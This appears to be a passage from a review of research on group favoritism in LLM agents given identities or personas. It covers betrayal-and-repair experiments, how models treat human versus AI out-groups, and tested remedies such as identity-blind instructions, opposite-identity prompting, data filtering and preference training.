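| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.7 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 | −0.9 |
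| o4-mini | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +3.3 | +3.4 |

After a betrayal, a reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, while an apology and restitution were about as effective as each other. The repairs ranked the same way by how much they restored sharing. Terra's favoritism toward its group ended at 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after restitution and 9.3 after a reprimand. After the reprimand, Terra shared almost as it had before the betrayal, though its stated identification was only 1.6 out of 6.

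Chen argues that a reprimand works because it shows agents their group's norms, and agents conform to them. A simpler possibility is that when the rest of the group condemned the attack, which they had gone along with, the victim had a reason to think better of each of them and to expect no further trouble. An apology from the two attackers gives the victim no new evidence about the others. A reprimand from outsiders would be a useful comparison, because it would condemn the attack without giving the victim new evidence about its own group.

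None of the three repairs restored relations with the attackers themselves. On the stronger models, the victim still gave them about zero points fifteen rounds later.

Other work suggests that models from different developers respond differently to compensation. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told pairs of agents running on the same model that one had just exploited the other. The exploiter could apologize and could also take on some of the other's penalty as compensation. GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both agents then cooperated in all 29. Mistral Large 3 offered it in every trial, but the recipient then cooperated only once. With Claude Opus 4.8, both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 trials with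 compensation and in 9 of 16 with an apology alone.

These agents chose whether to compensate, so the figures can't show what compensation caused. No groups were involved either. But the figures make it risky to assume that Chen's ranking of apology and restitution, which comes from OpenAI models, holds for models from all developers. They also give another reason not to rely on what agents say. When Mistral had cooperated and its opponent had defected, Mistral still apologized in all 30 trials with no earlier history, and then both agents defected.

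### When the other side is human

A prompt can also change favoritism simply by describing the other group differently. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini in the minimal-group study described earlier. The agent chose one of 13 columns of payoffs. Column 7 was close to even, and lower columns favored the agent's own group. The table shows the average column chosen when one recipient came from each group.

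| Payoffs | Other group are agents | Other group are humans |
|---|---|---|
| Out-group loses about twice what the in-group gains | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Losses and gains are equal | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Out-group loses about half what the in-group gains | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 7.1, so the favoritism disappeared when the out-group was human. When the out-group was made up of agents, the favoritism could be harsh. In the first set of payoffs, the even option gives both recipients zero, while column 5, which is close to the agents' average, gives the in-group member 4 points and takes 5 from the out-group member. In the third set, one agent chose the most extreme column, which gave its "classmate" 19 points and took 14 from the other recipient.

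The comparison has a problem because each agent's profile described it as a student at a boarding school. The agents in the first condition were therefore playing children dividing points between schoolmates. Telling them that the other group was human may have reminded them that they were AI systems in a study, which could weaken both the role-play and the favoritism. The agents also kept no points for themselves, so it's unclear whether the same change would matter in a task where giving points to others meant keeping fewer.

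The protection was fragile, because doubt about whether the other side was really human could bring the favoritism back.

Humans were also an exception when *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whose answers models accept. Twelve open-weight models saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer. With no groups mentioned, the models adopted that answer 13.3 percent of the time. A model assigned to Group Blue adopted it only 4.2 percent of the time when the peers belonged to Group Green. When the prompt called the model an AI assistant and the peers human, the rate was 11.8 percent, not reliably different from the rate with no groups mentioned. When the peers were GPT models and the tested model came from another family, the rate was 6.9 percent.

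One explanation given in the study is that developers train models to defer to people. Another is that models already assume unlabeled study participants are human, so calling them human changes little. The second explanation doesn't require humans to have any special status. The study's results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Strikingly, though, an arbitrary color produced a larger drop than a real difference between model families.

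Models treat humans and machines inconsistently across tasks. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found conflicting preferences when eight models had to delegate decisions to one or the other. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that models cooperated at different rates depending on whether they were told they were playing against themselves or "another AI agent".

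Other details in a description can reduce the influence of the group label. In Chen's societies with rich and poor groups, hiding each agent's wealth raised GPT-4.1 mini's favoritism from 4.0 points to 6.7. When the description included the amounts, the model apparently based its decisions partly on them.

### Strangers and known individuals

A new label most clearly changes how models treat strangers. It redirected sharing in 14 of 15 OpenAI models, including Astra, which had split evenly in ordinary play. Describing the other side as human also changed how agents treated people they knew nothing about, but the evidence on sharing comes from one small 2024 model. Wang and colleagues kept the recipients anonymous, so their study can't show whether an agent would spare a human who had treated it badly.

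Mistreatment mainly changes relations with known individuals. Attackers lost nearly everything on 14 of 15 models, and their companions lost a great deal on 12. A useful follow-up would test whether a betrayed agent also turns against strangers who share its group label. If it did, two hostile members could damage the standing of people they had never met.

An invitation to join another group doesn't move the boundary unless the agent accepts it, and the models differ most in whether they accept. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually leave when another group invites them, while Terra almost never does. However, after a script moved Terra to a new group, it favored that group even over old companions, and when its own group attacked it, it stopped sharing with almost everyone.

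## Ways of reducing the effect

Developers who give a model an identity usually want it to play the character without showing favoritism or losing accuracy. To reduce these effects, they can change the instructions that come with the identity, the information the model has about other agents, the identity itself or the model's weights. Five of the studies described above tested such changes, all on models from 2024 or earlier.

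### Warnings against stereotypes

Gupta and colleagues tried twelve remedies on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose accuracy had fallen sharply when it played a disabled or religious person. They started from the persona prompt that tells the model to stay true to the role's "characteristics and attributes". Most remedies added a sentence to this prompt, such as "Make sure that you don't make any stereotypical assumptions about this role." The others gave the character expertise.

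The table shows how much accuracy the second persona in each pair lost relative to the first. Each figure averages the published losses on four subjects, and remedies with several wordings have one figure per wording.

| Change to the prompt | Able-bodied to disabled | Atheist to religious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48%, 26% | 51%, 46% |
| Do your best within this role | 39%, 51% | 83%, 71% |
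| Don't stereotype this role | 35%, 33% | 40%, 44% |
| This role is as able as any human | 25%, 25% | 54%, 59% |
| The character has unspecified expertise | 48%, 26%, 50% | 64%, 74%, 20% |
| The character has the relevant profession | 6% | 1% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the general warnings had little or no effect. This is fair for the religious persona but a bit too harsh for the disabled one. Telling GPT-3.5 that the role was as able as any human cut the disabled persona's loss by more than 40 percent, although the remaining loss of a quarter is still serious. Asking the model to do its best made the religious persona much worse, probably because both wordings of the request told it to stay within the "scope" or "confines" of the role.

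The results also vary widely. Calling the character "an expert in the subject" reduced the religious persona's loss to 20 percent but raised the disabled persona's to 50 percent. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so part of this variation is likely noise.

Naming a profession was the only method that worked reliably. The physically disabled person became a physically disabled historian for history questions and a physically disabled lawyer for law questions. This requires knowing the subject in advance, and some requests have no obvious profession, such as Gupta and colleagues' example of a poem that explains magnetism to a five-year-old. Adding a profession also changes the character, so GPT-3.5 may have kept its stereotype of disabled people but associated historians with history more strongly.

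All of these figures compare two personas, so a remedy could also narrow the gap by making the able-bodied or atheist persona less accurate, and the published losses don't rule that out.

### An instruction to ignore who is speaking

Lei and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o, which had preferred answers from peers who resembled its assigned character. They tested three remedies on MMLU-Pro questions:

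- The identity-blind instruction told the model that it was acting as a persona but that "your judgment on facts must remain objective". It was to judge each answer by its correctness and not by who gave it.
- Structured counterfactual reasoning had the model list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, and then decide.
- The heterogeneous perspective ensemble had the model write down what an imaginary Logician and an imaginary Skeptic would say before it decided.

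All three methods lowered the tribe coefficient, which measures how much more often the model adopts a wrong answer from a similar peer than from a dissimilar one. The identity-blind instruction lowered it most, followed by counterfactual reasoning and then the imaginary advisers. Lei and colleagues show the reductions only in a chart, so their ranking is clearer than their exact sizes.

The remedy that worked best only adds a few sentences to one prompt, while the other two each take three rounds of questions. This is a little surprising, since the other two let the model reason in writing and the standard prompt doesn't. But asking for reasons why each peer might be right could backfire when both are wrong.

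A lower tribe coefficient doesn't guarantee better answers, because dissimilar peers may now mislead the model as easily as similar ones do.

Ignoring the speaker can also discard useful information about who is likely to know the answer. Hiding the peers' descriptions, which brought the coefficient close to zero, discards the same information but doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Hiding them may not work if the agents have interacted before, because a familiar name can reveal a peer's group.

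### Why one instruction worked better than another

The exam experiments and the peer experiments used different models, tasks and instructions, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered, though other results narrow the possibilities somewhat.

GPT-4o is newer than GPT-3.5 and probably better at following an instruction that qualifies its role, but this explains at most part of the difference, because some warnings have little effect on it. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o generic warnings with no identity assigned. "Do not discriminate based on the basis of political stances" reduced the gap between its support for Democratic and Republican statements only from 3.96 points to 3.00. Asking it to be mindful of bias left the gap at 3.78, and asking for unbiased responses left it at 3.54. The same explicit warning about gender worked far better, reducing the gap between its answers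 about men and women from 1.52 to 0.43.

The wording matters. On the same model and questions, the religious persona's loss ranged from 1 percent to 83 percent depending on which of Gupta and colleagues' remedies was used. The identity-blind instruction is also more specific than their warnings. It identifies the information to ignore and separates playing a character from judging facts. With a warning against stereotypes, the model has to work out which of the role's characteristics are stereotypes, just after being told that it is "critical" to stay true to those characteristics.

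The task may also have helped, because ignoring a line about somebody else seems easier than ignoring a supposed limit of one's own character. Researchers could test this by adding the identity-blind sentences to the exam prompts and running both models.

### Assigning the opposite identity

Dong and colleagues proposed using an assigned identity to correct a model's default bias. GPT-4o leans Democratic by default, so they told it that it was a Republican. This method relies on the effect of an assigned identity, which the other remedies try to reduce.

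GPT-4o favored the Democratic statements by 3.96 points by default and the Republican ones by 1.44 points when answering as a Republican. The Republican identity therefore reversed the lean and made it 64 percent smaller. The paper compares only the sizes of the two gaps, which makes it look as if some of the original lean remained.

The size and direction of the resulting gap depend on the model and the details of the prompt. In this table, a negative gap means the model favors the Democratic statements, and a positive gap means it favors the Republican ones. The gaps come from the paper's published averages and shifts. Those for Gemini and Llama 2 are approximate because the researchers left out statements that the models wouldn't answer.

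| Model and prompt | Gap with no identity | Gap as a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, label and belief (main test) | −3.96 | +1.44 |
| GPT-4o, label only | −3.96 | +1.87 |
| GPT-4o, belief only | −3.96 | −2.62 |
| GPT-4o, label and research definition | −3.96 | +3.10 |
| GPT-4o, main prompt, asked for reasons | −4.20 | +0.10 |
| ChatGPT, main prompt | −3.98 | +0.81 |
| Gemini, main prompt | −3.98 | −0.40 |
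| Llama 2, main prompt | −2.53 | +1.05 |

The research definition of a Republican made GPT-4o lean almost as far toward Republicans as it had toward Democrats. Asking for reasons happened to make it almost exactly neutral. A developer would have to measure the gap for each model and prompt, and adjust the wording until the gap was small.

Partisan answers on different issues can offset one another, so a model with a gap of zero could still give a strongly partisan answer on a single issue, perhaps one that opened with "As a Republican". Assigning both parties at once doesn't make the model neutral either, since it left GPT-4o close to its default lean.

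For gender, assigning the opposite identity reduced the favoritism toward women without reversing it. When GPT-4o played a man, the gap between its answers about men and about women fell from 1.52 to 0.28, slightly below the 0.43 achieved with the explicit warning. But 0.50 of that 1.24-point drop came from the model becoming less opposed to hostile statements about women. Dong and colleagues consider it an advantage that the identity works in both directions. That change in the answers about women seems hard to justify, since a one-sentence warning softened the answers about men to a comparable degree. In the older ChatGPT, a man's identity narrowed the gap from 1.76 to 0.60 and also made the answers about women slightly kinder.

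### Filtering partisan text

Changing a model's training data could reduce the bias without a special prompt. Hu and colleagues tested this after finding that training on partisan tweets made models much more hostile to "them". They trained seven versions of the smallest GPT-2, one of them on all the tweets. For the other six, they kept either half or none of the positive sentences about the in-group, the negative sentences about the out-group, or both.

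Removing half of the sentences that expressed solidarity or hostility from the partisan training text made only a small difference. Removing all of one kind reduced both biases further. When Hu and colleagues removed all of both kinds, solidarity and hostility fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and solidarity almost disappeared. So a modest amount of such text seems to be enough for a model to learn these biases, and a filter that catches only half of it won't help much.

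The filter targeted the same kinds of sentence that the test counts, which made success more likely. A model could still express contempt for a group in other kinds of sentence. GPT-2's sentences about "them" became slightly more negative even though its training data had no negative out-group sentences, so it must have learned some hostility from the rest of the tweets.

Filtering everything also removed GPT-2's general tendency to write positively, and a large-scale filter would delete legitimate praise and criticism. Hu and colleagues filtered only the extra training data, not the much larger body of text GPT-2 was originally trained on. They didn't assign the filtered models an identity, so it's unknown whether a persona prompt would bring the hostility back.

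### Training on preferred answers

Prama and colleagues trained three older models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, to respond more neutrally. They collected 3,000 "We are" and "They are" sentences with high bias scores, written with a conservative identity, a liberal identity or none. GPT-4.1 then wrote a moral judgment of each sentence and a neutral version of that judgment that included several perspectives.

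They used these judgments in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to produce the neutral judgment when given the sentence. Direct preference optimization also used the biased judgment, as an example of what not to write. If n is the neutral answer and b the biased one, training minimizes

loss = −log σ( k · [ log(P(n) / P₀(n)) − log(P(b) / P₀(b)) ] )

where P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the neutral answer gains probability relative to the biased one. The constant k controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Older methods need a separate model to score the answers, and this one doesn't.

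Prama and colleagues got the best results by combining the two. With no identity assigned, Llama's score for warmth toward "us" fell from 64.1 to 22.6, and its score for hostility toward "them" fell from 75.4 to 18.4. When they instead put one to three examples in the prompt, the scores fell by at most 22 percent, and often by much less.

According to the paper's summary, the method cut "sentiment divergence" by up to 69 percent, but the results include larger cuts. Llama's hostility score fell by 76 percent. On the dictionary measure of happy words, the gap between "We are" and "They are" sentences fell from 0.47 to 0.05, almost 90 percent. That comparison is doubtful because 0.47 is also the gap reported for the main experiment, which used larger and mostly newer models.

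These figures measure how biased the sentences were overall. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much hostility an assigned identity added.

| Model | Added by conservative identity, before training | After training | Added by liberal identity, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 20.2 | 17.1 | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
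| Gemma-2 | 29.0 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 5.6 |

Training reduced hostile language in all three models, but it reliably reduced the effect of the identity on hostility only in Gemma-2, where it nearly eliminated the effect of the conservative identity. In Llama, both identities still added almost as much hostility as before, though from a lower starting point, and in GPT-2 they added slightly more. The identities also added less warmth toward "us" after training, except in GPT-2 as a liberal.

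The scores may also overstate how well the method works. GPT-4.1 both wrote the neutral judgments and judged the bias, so the models could have learned to write what GPT-4.1 in particular rates as neutral. After training, words such as "family-owned", "services" and "announce" appeared only in the "We are" sentences. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models writing company announcements instead of political slogans.

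Prama and colleagues report that the trained models' writing stayed consistent and varied. If so, training has an advantage over disabling the connections that carry the bias, which damaged ordinary language ability.

### Costly decisions, new identities and role-play

These five papers tested remedies on exam answers, agreement with statements and the tone of sentences, but not on decisions that required the model to give something up. Chen did test repairs after a betrayal on sharing of this kind, but they restored an agent's favoritism toward its group. A new study could easily add the identity-blind instruction to Chen's sharing task, once with no history and once after ten rounds in which each group favored itself. Even if the instruction overcomes the effect of a group label alone, it might do little after the model has seen many examples of favoritism.

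There is also little evidence on new identities. Prama and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same three conditions, so their results don't establish whether a model assigned the identity of a nationalist or a football fan would also become less hostile. The identity-blind instruction is more promising because it doesn't mention any particular identity, but Lei and colleagues didn't test it on named groups such as parties or nationalities.

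No paper directly measured how much legitimate role-play a remedy removes. The closest evidence is the vocabulary of Prama and colleagues' trained models. The liberal persona still favored words such as "justice" and "equality", and the conservative one "tradition" and "values". This suggests that the personas kept some of their politics, although a persona can use these words without giving opinions that fit it.

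Lower hostility is an improvement for some uses but not others. If a pollster needs simulated voters to be as hostile as real ones, a remedy that made every persona polite would make the simulation inaccurate in a different way.
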